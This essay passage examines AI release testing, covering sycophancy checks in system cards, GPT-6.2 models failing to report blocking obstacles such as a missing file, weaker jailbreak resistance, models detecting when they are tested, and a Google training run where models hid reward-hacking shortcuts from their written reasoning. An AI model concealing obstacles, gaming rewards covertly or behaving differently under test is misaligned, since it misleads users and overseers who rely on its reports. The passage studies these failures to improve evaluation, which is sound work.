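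The commitment to block launches on testers' judgement addresses the April decision most directly, but it is hard to turn into an acceptance test. For example, if two of ten testers object, a rule set in advance could hold the release until someone has investigated why. That would probably have delayed the April update, but it would also delay some harmless ones, since experienced testers can dislike a change of tone that does no damage.

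### Evidence from later releases

OpenAI's later system cards, which report its tests of a model, cover a wider range of checks. The December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, includes benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The two models compared in the card scored 0.826 and 0.911 on emotional reliance. A model scores well by avoiding answers that OpenAI's policies forbid. An answer can comply with those policies and still flatter the user, so these scores are at best indirect evidence about sycophancy.

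Before using GPT-6 Astra internally, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that could block internal use. This check comes earlier than any described for GPT-4o, but OpenAI introduced it as part of its protection against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of deception towards users and of mental health conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. It also has a section on hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Here a complaint only identifies a case worth examining, and the developers can still work out the correct answer, whereas using complaints as a reward makes the user's reaction the standard.

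None of the card's headings on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy, though another section could include tests of it. The published cards therefore support OpenAI's claim that it would check more kinds of behaviour before release, but they are weaker evidence that it kept its specific promise about sycophancy.

### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI's tests found a regression that users might easily have missed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents two models that carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. In two tests, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

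Suppose a user asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales reports, but the file for June is missing. The model summarises the other eleven and presents the result as the whole year. The user may press thumbs-up because nothing in the answer reveals the gap. A tester who removed the file on purpose knows that the answer should mention it is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception".

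OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Like the emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, these instructions change only the model's input, so they protect only people who use a product that includes them. Another company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would have to write and test similar instructions.

The tests also showed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), according to the system card findings reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI responded before release by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

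The developers looked for specific faults, found some and published them, which is an improvement on the GPT-4o release. But they released models that were worse than their predecessor in one known respect. That can be reasonable if the other improvements are large enough and the instructions work. A rule like Kintsugi's, which accepts no loss on protected behaviour, would have rejected the models if reporting obstacles had been a protected behaviour and the models had been tested without the added instructions.

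Good test scores may also be weaker evidence about newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being able to detect when it was being tested. A model that can do this may behave differently in a test than in use, whereas the delivery robot can't detect that a trip is part of an evaluation. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. The scores alone can't confirm this judgement about the trend, but it is a good reason to compare test results with records of how people use the model.

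### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this reasoning was accidentally exposed to a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get credit for a task without doing it as intended. No coach had asked for a change, but the error shows how a badly placed penalty can make a measure unreliable.

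Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent over the same run. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the model had become much more honest.

A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The second may be easier to learn because the model keeps the reward that the shortcut brings. Suppose a model takes 50 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 40 of them. After training with the penalty, it still takes 50 but mentions only 16. Visible shortcuts have fallen by 60 per cent, but the behaviour the developers wanted to change is as common as before. To find the other 34, developers now have to check the work itself, for instance by running a program on cases that the model hasn't seen.

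Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without a penalty, the reasoning can remain useful for finding shortcuts, though a model may not mention all of them. In this incident, some went unmentioned even before the penalty took effect.

The same precaution would have helped with GPT-4o. Developers who train on user ratings can keep a separate measure out of the training, such as how often the model corrects a mistaken user, and use it only to decide whether to release the model. As with any test set, they would need new questions after using it to choose among many versions.
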